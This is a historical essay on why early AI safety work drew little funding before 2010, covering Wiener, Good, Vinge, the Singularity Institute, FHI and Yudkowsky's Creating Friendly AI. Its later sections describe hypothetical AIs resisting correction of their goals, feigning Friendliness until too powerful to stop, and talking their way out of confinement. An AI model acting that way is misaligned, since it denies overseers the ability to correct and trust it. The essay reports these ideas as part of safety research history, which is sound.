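# Why early AI safety research drew little money or attention, and what the field was like before 2010

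## What did AI, and worry about AI, look like around 2000?

AI safety is research on keeping artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. Around 2000, neither "AI safety" nor "AI alignment" was yet the name of a field. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) calls a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which can be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. People who feared at the time that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe for humanity (AI risk, for short) wrote instead about "Friendly AI", the "Singularity" and the "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, says that the purpose of the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit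 that dates from 2000, was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

Two bodies of early work fit the later label "AI safety". A few dozen people, most of them outside computer science departments, wrote about how a very capable AI could escape human control and what might prevent it. A separate group of academics studied how to build machines that follow or reason with ethical principles, a field called machine ethics.

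*Timeline of AI safety* treats 2000 to 2012 as one period, in which the first organisations appeared in close contact with transhumanism, the movement for using technology to extend human lifespan, abilities and intelligence. It dates the subject's entry into the mainstream from 2013. To explain why the early field drew so little money, it is safer to stop at about 2010, because two developments around then could have changed the field's fortunes. Effective altruism, a movement that directs money and careers to where its members judge they do most good, was taking shape between 2009 and 2012, and neural networks took off in 2012.

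### What the machines could do

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It could play only chess, and it searched around 200 million positions a second, scoring them with an evaluation function its engineers had tuned for the game.

Most of the AI in daily use was less visible. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Waltz, then head of computer science research at the NEC Research Institute, pointed to bank systems that detected attempted credit card fraud, telephone systems that handled speech, and Intellipath, a program for diagnosis in pathology. Intellipath was an expert system, a program that stores what specialists know about a narrow subject and draws conclusions from it, so it was no use outside that subject.

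Fraud detection is an example of the other main approach, statistical learning. Engineers gave a program many past transactions, each labeled honest or fraudulent, and an algorithm adjusted numerical weights until the program's output matched the labels as closely as it could. The result was a good detector of one kind of fraud in one kind of data. For a new task, engineers needed new examples and usually had to choose by hand which features of the data to measure.

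Speech recognition worked on similar lines. By the end of the 1990s companies sold it for dictation, computer commands and telephone services. The statistical method behind it, the hidden Markov model, came out of government-sponsored cryptography research in the 1960s, according to Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research*. The model represents an utterance as a chain of hidden states, roughly the successive sounds, each of which produces a stretch of acoustic signal with some probability. The program estimates those probabilities from recordings, then searches for the sequence of words most likely to have produced a given signal, and neither step requires a representation of what the words mean.

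Machines that had to act in the physical world were further behind. In March 2004 the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) offered a prize for a driverless vehicle that could cross some 140 miles of desert. The best entry covered fewer than eight miles. Five vehicles finished a comparable course the next year, which shows how quickly a well-defined problem could be solved, though driving on an empty desert track is much easier than driving in a city.

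None of these systems came close to what researchers would later call artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks humans can. They could not apply what they had learned on one task to another, hold a sensible conversation on an open topic, or form a plan in an unfamiliar setting. Some of the field's founders thought it had stalled. At a panel at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2011, Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of neural networks in the 1950s, asked why no robot could yet go in and repair Japan's damaged nuclear reactors. MIT Technology Review's *Unthinking Machines* (2011) reports that the panelists blamed a turn away from curiosity and towards narrow applications.

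### The AI winters

In 1955 four researchers, including Marvin Minsky, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer of work at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The foundation gave $7,500. Early results were good. By 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw had a program that proved theorems in logic. Researchers began to make bold forecasts, and as these spread to the public they grew into what the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) calls "excessive claims".

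DARPA began funding AI in 1962 and provided most American support for the field into the 1990s. Its terms were generous at first. According to the National Research Council, one MIT project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI with few specific objectives. Later the agency moved towards applied research with military uses. Relying so heavily on one funder made the field vulnerable to changes in that funder's expectations. One such change brought heavy criticism of a programme at the Stanford Research Institute, which had built a mobile robot called Shakey, despite the programme's achievements in planning and machine vision.

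An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and reputation that follows disappointing results. Wikipedia's article *AI winter* counts two major ones, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993, with smaller episodes around them. Machine translation had already fallen short of expectations by 1966. In Britain, AI research shrank sharply after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973. DARPA also cut funding in 1973 and 1974, after losing patience with a speech-understanding programme at Carnegie Mellon University.

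Money came back in the early 1980s with expert systems. At a 1984 panel of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, published as McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), *The Dark Ages of AI*, Roger Schank of Yale described the mood. A property developer had told him of plans for an industrial park full of expert-system companies. The developer thought such systems contained everything a person knows, and Schank told him that nobody knew how to do that yet. Schank also said that a colleague had warned him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. He had replied that he could do it in ten years, and he admitted to the panel that he had not.

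Drew McDermott, also of Yale, opened the same panel with a worst case. He imagined that within five years the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project would go nowhere, the start-ups would fail, funding would dry up and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. Some colleagues already called this the "AI Winter". McDermott thought it unlikely, and DARPA's representative on the panel expected government funding to continue.

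The market for Lisp machines, expensive computers made for running AI programs, collapsed in 1987. The Strategic Computing Initiative cancelled new spending on AI in 1988, and the Fifth Generation project's original goals faded in the 1990s. Speech Technology reports that even speech recognition, which had found a market, lost DARPA money in the late 1990s.

The renaming is harder to document than the cuts, but there are signs of it. In the 1990s the same association reported to DARPA on what the field could offer. *A Report to ARPA on Twenty-First Century Intelligent Systems*, edited by Grosz and Davis, left "AI" out of its title but used it in the text. Researchers worked on "machine learning", "intelligent agents" or "knowledge-based systems", names that had fewer bad associations for a funding agency. Embarrassment was only part of the reason. Many people who built useful systems had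 come from statistics or electrical engineering and, as the National Research Council points out, had often not thought of themselves as AI researchers. Whatever their reason, people who hesitated to call a working product AI had little interest in discussing machines smarter than themselves.

### Warnings already in print

The public did worry about AI, but mostly about its social effects. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at the magazine *Science*, told the 1984 panel about fears he had heard at a seminar for people from all walks of life. They feared surveillance, losing their jobs to machines, and becoming cogs in a vast and rigid system. Waldrop thought AI researchers should take a public position on such fears, much as physicists had on arms control. The idea that machines might overpower humanity was, with a few exceptions, a theme for fiction. Three of these exceptions mattered most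 to the people who took up the subject around 2000.

The earliest came from Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, so its makers can always step in and change its course. His counterexample was the checkers-playing programs IBM already had. They gave numerical weights to such things as pieces gained and freedom of movement, then reviewed the record of past games and reset the weights to fit the games that had ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, a program of this type could beat the person who had written it.

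Wiener thought a machine's speed alone could make it dangerous, even if it was no more intelligent than people. Human beings might be able in principle to understand everything a machine does, but only reach that understanding long after the damage was done. An off switch doesn't help an operator who cannot tell in time that something has gone wrong. Wiener suggested that if a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, its owner may go bankrupt from making too many unsaleable bottles before he finds out that he should have stopped six months earlier. His graver example was a machine that learns to conduct nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, since enough real experience would probably have wiped out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may sacrifice the nation to win on points.

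Norbert Wiener wrote that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire", but he didn't explain how to be sure. At the end of the article, he urges scientists to use their imagination about where new techniques may lead, which is good advice but doesn't give them a specific problem to work on.

Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, focused on the machine's intelligence itself. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. The usual word today is superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine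 could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

Good gave that condition, which contains the whole safety problem, only half a sentence. His section headings concern how to build the machine, and cover information retrieval, assemblies of brain cells and the theory of meaning. He also wanted it built soon. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine.

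Good came closer to a plan in other passages, which Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012), collected in the timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity*. In 1959 Good wrote that the outcome could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he considered the suggestion that operators could simply cut the power. He answered that a clever enough machine could recommend who its operators should be, make sure they were well paid, and eventually have robots replace them. He called for an association to consider the matter and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. The first organisation listed in *Timeline of AI safety* dates from 2000.

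Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, popularized the term "Singularity". His own list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, dates his first printed piece on the subject to the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, but a talk he gave ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium was more widely read. In that talk, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used the term for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change too fast and too strange to foresee. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this estimate largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said that a levelling off of hardware progress in the early 2000s would count against it.

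Vinge quoted Good's passage, including its condition, and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He then argued that the obvious safeguards would fail. If people kept the machine locked up, it would be like a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than the prisoner does, and within a few years of its own time it could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. If people instead built rules into its mind, like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, rules strict enough to be safe would also make it less capable than rivals without them, and competition would favour the rivals. He thought the same competitive pressure made a ban useless. He saw human extinction as one possible result. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, later called dangers on this scale existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction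 or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

Unlike Wiener, Vinge included a list of projects, such as mixed teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments, better interfaces, and electronic links to nerves, all aimed at raising human intelligence with the help of machines. He had hoped this approach would be clearly safer, but admitted he could not show that it was. He proposed no research on how to make a superhuman AI safe, and his arguments against confinement and rules gave readers little reason to try.

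Burden et al. describe most thinking about the problem before 2000 as extremely speculative. They find it reasonable that the astronomer Martin Rees, in his book *Our Final Century*, placed Vinge at the edge of "the visionary fringe" or beyond it. "Speculative" is a fair description of Vinge's predicted dates and Good's intelligence explosion, since nobody had evidence either way, but it fits Wiener less well because he reasoned from programs that were already running.

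Few computer scientists nevertheless took up his line of thought, and the discussion moved to the internet. In September 1998, subscribers to the Extropians mailing list, a transhumanist forum, spent two weeks arguing with Vinge about the Singularity. The surviving selection of posts, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), includes several by the economist Robin Hanson and two by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was 19 and would help found the Singularity Institute two years later.

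## Who worked on AI risk before 2010, and where?

### The mailing lists

The Extropians list, on which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued with Vinge in 1998, brought together several people who later worked on AI risk. Its name plays on "entropy", the natural tendency towards decay, which Extropians thought living beings ought to be able to defy (Ough, 2025, *The Anti-Catastrophe League*). Nick Bostrom joined in the 1990s. Other members included Anders Sandberg, a fellow Swede who took a doctorate in computational neuroscience, and some of the people who later helped start cryptocurrencies. Every subscriber received every message, so Yudkowsky, a teenager who had left high school to teach himself, could argue with professors.

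In 1998 Bostrom also co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which later ran an annual conference called TransVision. Transhumanists talked about AI, but also about life extension, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, and building materials and machines atom by atom (nanotechnology).

Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagreed early about the central question in AI risk, whether a superintelligence would act morally. In a message to the Extropians list in December 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) quoted and attacked Bostrom's view. Bostrom had written that some very intelligent people are wicked, and that he saw no reason why this should become impossible above a certain level of intelligence. He thought a superintelligence might be able to tell good from bad but would not necessarily act on that knowledge. He therefore wanted to build strong moral drives into it, linked to a moral system that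 valued human survival.

Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". If programmers put in a particular set of values, he replied, they would get some wrong. An AI with a rigid definition of "human" might keep people alive forever in misery and forbid them even to relieve their boredom. Any error in the first version would either cancel out or grow, and nobody could say where a growing error would end. He wanted an AI that looked for correct moral answers, whatever they turned out to be, and he thought it would be immoral to make sure it was kind to humans. He gave a 1% chance that constraints on an AI could lead to paradise instead of extermination.

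Yudkowsky had been building a case for this since 1997, and he reconstructs it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of a series of essays about his own mistakes. He argued that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth nothing and no choice is better than any other, so that possibility can be ignored when comparing choices. People could therefore act as if life had a meaning without knowing what it was. Humans had argued about the answer for thousands of years, so they needed a superintelligence to find it. Anyone who objected that the superintelligence would wipe out humanity had to be claiming either that this would be right or that nothing is right, and in the second case there was no reason not to build it.

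Yudkowsky later found many faults in this. The most important for AI was his unstated assumption that any mind that worked out what it "should" do would be compelled to do it. Bostrom had already distinguished between knowing what one should do and being compelled to do it in his message.

The young Yudkowsky was also in a hurry because he feared that nanotechnology weapons would arrive before superintelligence. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical look at his record, quotes his early guess that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

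A Singularitarian mailing list, which Yudkowsky controlled, opened in March 1999. On 1 January 2000 he published *The Plan to Singularity* and posted it to that list, to the Extropians and to a third list called transhuman. The first message on another list, SL4, went out on 6 February. The name stood for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how strange a future a person could contemplate calmly. Subscribers discussed superintelligent AI and existential risks as well as transhumanism in general. Ideas moved between the lists because the same people belonged to several of them and posted the same documents to each.

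### The Singularity Institute sets out to build an AI

In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky proposed an institution to bring about the Singularity. On 27 July 2000 he founded one, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins). According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (the institute's name since 2013), the founders stated its main purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and the institute kept that wording until 2006. "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term for a self-improving AI designed to remain beneficial to humanity. The institute therefore began as a project to build a superintelligence, and safety was one of the features its founders wanted the machine to have.

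The institute's plans changed within weeks. By September 2000 Yudkowsky had declared large parts of *The Plan to Singularity* obsolete. He added a note that starting an AI industry might be unnecessary and that the institute did not currently intend to use open-source development for its AI. The institute began accepting donations in April 2001. Two months later, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described the design features he thought a benevolent AI would need.

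In July 2001 the institute launched Flare, a project led by Dmitriy Myshkin to create a programming language for AI development. It cancelled the project in 2003. Creating a programming language is a large undertaking, and the institute was still looking for its first engineers. Until then it relied heavily on volunteers. In September 2002 it appointed Christian Rovner to coordinate them, and a month later it set up a mailing list for them. In April 2003 Yudkowsky wrote to the SL4 list that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he was planning a book on rationality to attract talented people.

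### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky gradually gave up the belief that a superintelligence would be moral by default. By 2001 he was recommending Friendly AI as a precaution. He thought engineers should choose a design they knew would be Friendly over one that might not be. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he recalls that he was still unsure then whether a superintelligence that turned everything within its reach into paperclips was possible.

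In 2002 Yudkowsky drafted a paper on general intelligence that took the human mind as its starting point. A reader, Emil Gilliam, remarked that Yudkowsky's idea of AI closely resembled his idea of human intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that a completely alien design would probably be too hard for human engineers to understand as they built it. He later thought this a poor excuse. He wrote that an engineer who truly understands how something works can usually build it in another form, and that only someone who does not understand flight believes an aeroplane needs feathers.

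By his own account, Yudkowsky changed his view because of a science-fiction story he was trying to write. Its plot depended on a physical effect that forced events towards a certain outcome without any thought. He already had two examples of processes that produce improbable results, human intelligence and natural selection, and had treated them as opposites. The effect in the story gave him a third example, which made him look for what all three had in common. He settled on the idea of an optimization process, which limits the future to a small range of possible outcomes.

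Described this way, intelligence no longer had any built-in connection with morality. An AI has a model that links its possible actions to their outcomes, and a utility function that ranks those outcomes. With a different utility function, the same AI would steer the world toward different outcomes. Yudkowsky re-examined the goal system he had designed in 1997 and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity to no purpose. To the extent that the design was coherent, it would have turned everything it could reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

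The date of Yudkowsky's change of mind is uncertain. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* says he looked back at his old design in late 2002. LessWrong's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, a page he helped edit, places the last step in 2003. A reader who had followed events at the time commented in 2008 that most of it had happened about a year earlier than Yudkowsky said. Yudkowsky admits that he is not sure what order things happened in, "let alone what year". Nearly all the evidence for how he changed his mind comes from essays he wrote about six years later, when he had an obvious temptation to make a neat story of it. The starting point is much better documented, because the 1998 message survives.

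Whichever date is right, the institute's principal researcher wanted superintelligence to arrive as soon as possible for at least the institute's first two years, which complicates treating 2000 as the start of organised work on AI risk. A reader's quotation from Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) shows that he later decided he had to stop and say, "I don't know how to do this yet."

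### California, the Summits and LessWrong

Tyler Emerson became the institute's executive director in March 2004. A month later it made Michael Anissimov, a volunteer well known among transhumanists, its advocacy director. In February 2005 it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. Its audience still came largely from the mailing lists. It sponsored the TransVision conferences of 2004 and 2005, the second in Caracas. In 2005 its speakers addressed a life-extension conference and the Terasem Foundation, as well as an audience at Stanford.

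The Singularity Summit was an attempt to reach a wider audience. The first was a single day of talks and panels at Stanford on 13 May 2006, for academics, entrepreneurs and futurists. The second, in September 2007, lasted two days. The summit then moved to San Jose in October 2008, New York in October 2009 and San Francisco in August 2010. The talks covered AI safety, the pace of technological change and the philosophy of intelligent machines, and much of the conference was about the future in general. The institute had a handful of staff and ran the event every year until Singularity University bought the summit in 2012.

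Burden et al. write that the institute moved at some point from trying to create advanced AI towards dealing with the safety problems such an AI would pose, but that it is not clear when. The date is not clear from the tax forms either. In 2007 the institute changed its stated purpose to "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", which put safety first but kept the aim of building the machine. The 2010 version was closer to a research programme, with the aims of developing "the theory and particulars" of a safe self-improving AI and supporting a community of researchers. On paper, then, the shift was gradual and came several years after Yudkowsky had changed his own mind.

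Ben Goertzel, who ran his own project to build a general AI, became the institute's director of research in September 2007. It started a summer intern programme in 2008 and a visiting fellows programme in 2009, which brought people in for several weeks at a time. Emerson left early in 2009, and Michael Vassar announced in February that he was now president.

By then the discussion had moved from mailing lists to blogs. Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning, began in November 2006. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits Robin Hanson with launching it that month, but its summary of the period credits Yudkowsky with founding it. Yudkowsky certainly became one of its main writers. In November and December 2008 he and Hanson argued there about how suddenly a self-improving AI might overtake everyone else, and the institute later republished the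 exchange as Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

In February 2009 Yudkowsky set up LessWrong, a community blog where readers could publish their own posts. In April he finished the Sequences, a long series of essays that ranged from the theory of knowledge to AI safety and mostly taught how to reason. This was an indirect way to work on AI, but it brought in recruits. Many of the visiting fellows had first come across the institute through LessWrong.

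### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom took a more conventional route, joining the University of Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow in the early 2000s. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) there with a grant from the technology entrepreneur James Martin. The grant was enough to pay a few people for three years, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

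Sandberg (2024) writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the early institute had three salaried researchers besides the director. He was one of the first. At his interview in July 2005, he explained some neuroscience to the philosophers on the panel and showed that he could design web pages, and he started in January 2006. Toby Ord, a computer scientist who had turned to philosophy, was another early hire. Ough also calls the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler an early hire, but Sandberg dates Drexler's arrival to 2011 and, as a colleague, is the better source on this.

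The institute's first large project had little to do with AI. From 2006 to 2008 FHI took part in ENHANCE, an EU-funded programme on the ethics and social effects of human enhancement, in which the Oxford researchers studied drugs and other ways of improving thinking. Their grants and the outsiders on their appointment panels pushed them towards work that other academics would recognise. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute published 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this may have been written to satisfy grants.

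FHI also worked on two subjects closer to AI. In 2007 it held a workshop on whole brain emulation, which means copying a human mind into a computer by scanning and simulating the brain in detail. Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for it the next year. In 2008 Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković published the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and the institute held a conference on the same subject. Yudkowsky contributed to the book and spoke at the conference. Both covered AI alongside other risks, such as nuclear war and asteroid impacts.

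Sandberg is inconsistent about how much AI mattered at FHI. In one chapter of his history he calls it a major focus since the earliest days, and in another he writes that before about 2010 it "wasn't yet a core part of our academic research". The list of projects supports the second statement. Members discussed AI risk and worried about it, but most of their paid work was on other things. Burden et al. describe FHI as an institute that focuses on existential threats from advanced AI among other big questions, which fits its later years better than its first five.

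FHI's turn to AI came from a book on existential risk in general that Bostrom, its director, began writing in 2009. The chapter on AI kept growing until it replaced the rest. FHI held its first conference devoted explicitly to AI in January 2011. It hired Stuart Armstrong as a technical AI safety researcher that year and Daniel Dewey in 2012. Before 2011, Oxford had no post for technical work on AI safety, even though FHI was the only university institute whose director had been writing about the danger since the 1990s.

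### Researchers who wanted to build AGI

A few people who hoped to build AGI moved in the same circles as members of the Singularity Institute. They discussed the danger with those members while working on the technology that might cause it, which makes it hard to say who belonged to the field.

The clearest case is Goertzel, who spent much of his effort trying to build AGI during his roughly three years as the Singularity Institute's director of research. He ran a company, Novamente, that aimed to build a general AI, and he and Cassio Pennachin edited the volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), which included a chapter by Yudkowsky. In July 2008 Novamente and the institute together backed OpenCog, an open-source AGI project under his direction. Google's Summer of Code programme paid for 11 interns to work on OpenCog that summer, which was more than the number of permanent researchers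 at the institute.

Shane Legg, a New Zealander who would co-found the company DeepMind in 2010, took a more mathematical approach. He had studied in Switzerland under Marcus Hutter, a German computer scientist known for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. Legg took the risks seriously, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky's plan to work out a very reliable form of Friendliness before building a powerful AGI. In September 2008 he commented under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that this strategy was itself risky. He thought that someone who worked on Friendliness without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also expected Friendliness to take longer to solve than AGI, so a group that insisted on solving Friendliness first was unlikely to finish before its rivals.

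Yudkowsky replied that the two problems were not separate. He saw Friendliness as a kind of AGI research that ruled out a large share of possible designs because they were unstable, and he thought engineers could not add it as a module at the end. Legg answered that his point still held, because the institute was one small group among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods, and its work was unlikely to affect the future if others built AGI first.

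In the same discussion, Goertzel was less impressed by the novelty of the plan. He wrote that thinking hard about AGI because one does not yet know how to build it was already called "theoretical AI research", and that a fair share of academic AI researchers did it. He granted that Yudkowsky's motives were a little different from the usual ones. The early safety people were thus separated from academic AI partly by where they were employed. Legg's objection was harder to answer because it did not depend on doubting the danger.

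Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, also came to the subject from within AI. In 2008 he argued that AI systems with different goals would tend to develop the same drives, including self-preservation. Unlike Yudkowsky, he had an academic record in machine learning, and he was one of very few people with such a record who wrote about catastrophic risk from AI before 2010.

The Foresight Institute was peripheral to this group. Drexler and Christine Peterson founded it in California in 1986 to prepare the public for nanotechnology, and it gave people who worried about future technologies a place to meet in person. Yudkowsky rushed out a new version of his AI design, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, in time for a Foresight gathering in May 2000, two months before he and the Atkinses founded their own institute. Foresight's main subject remained nanotechnology, and none of its staff should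 be counted as working on AI risk.

### How many people were there?

Counting named people is a safer way to measure the early field than relying on the round figures on summary websites, which usually come without names. The table includes anyone who held a post at an organisation mainly concerned with advanced AI and its dangers. It assumes that people in senior posts worked full-time, although the surviving dates are not enough to confirm this.

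| Year | Full-time | Part of their time |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | None or one (Yudkowsky) | Brian and Sabine Atkins, Bostrom |
| 2005 | Two (Yudkowsky, Emerson) | Anissimov, Bostrom, other volunteers |
| 2009 | Three to six (Yudkowsky, Vassar, Anissimov, and up to three more) | Goertzel, Omohundro, Legg, the FHI researchers, visiting fellows |

By a strict definition, nobody was working full-time to prevent an AI catastrophe in 2000. A looser definition could include Yudkowsky, whose main occupation was writing about AI and who had helped found an institute that wanted its AI to be Friendly. But he still believed that a superintelligence would probably work out the right morals on its own.

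Yudkowsky had changed his mind by 2005, so he clearly counts as working full-time on AI risk that year. Emerson was the second, though his job was to run the organisation. Nobody at FHI worked on AI risk full-time in 2005, because it began work only at the end of the year, Sandberg had not yet arrived, and Bostrom also worked on several other subjects. Anissimov was advocacy director, but as a volunteer.

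Yudkowsky, Vassar and Anissimov are reasonably certain for 2009. The institute hired Anissimov as media director early that year. Amy Willey Labenz, the fourth, counts for a few months at most, because she joined as an intern in September and became chief compliance officer in December, after she uncovered a theft from the institute. Anna Salamon, co-author of the institute's paper on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, would be a fifth if she was on the staff for the whole year. The sixth is the combined time of the four people at FHI, assuming each spent a quarter of the week on AI. That is a generous estimate, since FHI was still busy with human enhancement.

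The total number of people working on AI risk should not include several larger groups. The OpenCog interns were helping to build an AGI. The visiting fellows stayed for weeks, and some of them worked on rationality. The total should also leave out Goertzel, who held a senior title at the Singularity Institute but had a company and a software project to run.

Most of the people in the 2009 row also spent time on management, publicity or conferences. Counting only researchers leaves Yudkowsky, perhaps Salamon, and the people at Oxford who spent part of their time on the subject. Yudkowsky spent the first months of that year finishing essays on how to think. The records certainly miss some people, but even doubling the highest figure gives only about a dozen. The few dozen people who contributed over the whole decade mostly had other jobs, and wrote to a mailing list in the evening or gave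 the subject a chapter in a book about something else.

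## What did the work on superintelligent AI say?

The few people who wrote at length about superintelligence before 2010 wrote essays rather than running experiments. They focused mostly on goals, arguing that a superintelligence would be very good at achieving its goals, so much would depend on what those goals were, whether its makers could correct a mistake, and how much time they would have to do so.

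### An AI that knows its goals may be wrong

*Creating Friendly AI* began as a "small subpaper" to *Coding a Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky's AI design. After eight months of work, he announced it to a mailing list in April 2001, in a message titled *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* By then the subpaper was more than twice as long as the rest of the paper.

In the June edition, Yudkowsky argued that designers could not rely on the AI being stupid or believing something false, because a machine that kept improving would get smarter and correct its false beliefs. He also assumed that nobody could restrain such a machine by force.

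In his design, Friendliness, roughly the benefit of humanity, is the only thing the AI wants for its own sake. It wants other things only to the extent that it expects them to lead to Friendliness. It improves itself, for example, because a more capable Friendly AI could do more good.

An AI that is certain of its goals has a reason to resist programmers who try to correct them, even if it feels no anger and has no wish for freedom. Suppose it has three goals and its programmers want to delete one. Its future self will work towards all three if it stops them, but only two if it doesn't. Stopping them is therefore better by the AI's current goals.

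Yudkowsky's remedy was to make the AI unsure of its own goals. It would treat its description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about something outside itself, which could be wrong, and it would treat what the programmers typed as evidence about what Friendliness really is.

He worked out an example with Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. An AI thinks there is a 90% chance that a certain action is Friendly, so out of 100,000 possible worlds, the action is Friendly in 90,000 and unFriendly in 10,000. The AI expects its programmers to notice and report 9,000 of the 10,000 bad cases, and to condemn the action by mistake in only 9 of the 90,000 good ones. If a programmer types that the action is unFriendly, the AI must be in one of 9,009 worlds, and the programmer is right in 9,000 of them. The AI's belief that the action is unFriendly rises from 10%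 to 9,000/9,009, or 99.9%. The increase is this large because the AI considers a false alarm so unlikely.

The AI also has a reason to keep listening to its programmers. Its description of Friendliness may be wrong, and they are its best way of finding out how. In Yudkowsky's example, a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90% chance of being correct, so the plan has an 81% chance of being truly Friendly.

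This works only while the AI believes that its programmers know something it doesn't. Yudkowsky accepted that a young AI might think a correction was mistaken, go along with it because it was unsure of itself, and plan to reverse it once it matured. He called that normal cognition. The design therefore offers the most protection while the AI is weak, and after that people have to hope it has learned the right thing.

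Yudkowsky himself found other weak points. The AI trusts its programmers partly because they told it to. If it later studies human nature and concludes there is a 0.2% chance that they are deluded about their own reliability, nothing they say can make it more than 99.8% sure. If they exaggerate, so that one in five of the statements they label "99% certain" turns out to be false, the AI will learn to read "99%" as 80%. If it caught them lying about something basic, it would have grounds to doubt everything they had given it, including its source code.

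He also knew that attaching a number to a goal was not enough. If typed statements just raise and lower the number, the AI may end up pursuing the statements instead of Friendliness. In his example, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and it decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. One version of the AI refuses correction because correction would mean fewer copies. Another concludes that its real goal is the programmer's satisfaction and offers to rewire his brain. A better version accepts the correction, but by then it has already transformed the Midwest. The best version asks before it starts, because a ten-second delay does less harm than a mistake of that size.

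Yudkowsky thought that an AI whose goals had gone wrong would probably pretend to be Friendly until it was too powerful to stop. He proposed a "flight recorder", a tamper-proof record of every input and the exact clock tick at which it arrived. Programmers could use it to reconstruct the AI's state at any past moment and search for when it first decided to hide something. He expected only very well-funded projects to be able to afford one, and doubted that the Singularity Institute would have enough money for it at the start.

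All of this is design on paper, and the mathematics is mostly arithmetic. Yudkowsky says he pulled the probabilities "out of a hat", although he chose their proportions deliberately. In one example, an AI has seen lightning followed by thunder and tries to make thunder by flashing its own monitor. It starts out 80% confident that this will work. Its confidence falls to about 17% after one failed attempt and to 1% after a second, when trying again is no longer worthwhile. Yudkowsky thought this way of learning from failure was mathematically consistent, but wrote that he couldn't be bothered to prove it. He offered to credit by name anyone who sent in a proof or disproof.

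He had also looked briefly for earlier work on the idea, found none, and asked readers which search terms to use. Computer scientists had for many years studied how machines learn from the results of their actions, a field called reinforcement learning. A referee from that field could have told him where to look.

Some readers nevertheless admired the document. Ben Goertzel, then chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. But according to Burden et al., Yudkowsky has said that most of his work from before 2002 is obsolete.

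### What humanity would want

*Creating Friendly AI* describes how a machine might learn what is right, but gives only a rough idea of what the machine should find. Yudkowsky (2004) tried to specify this more fully in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, without writing a list of moral rules.

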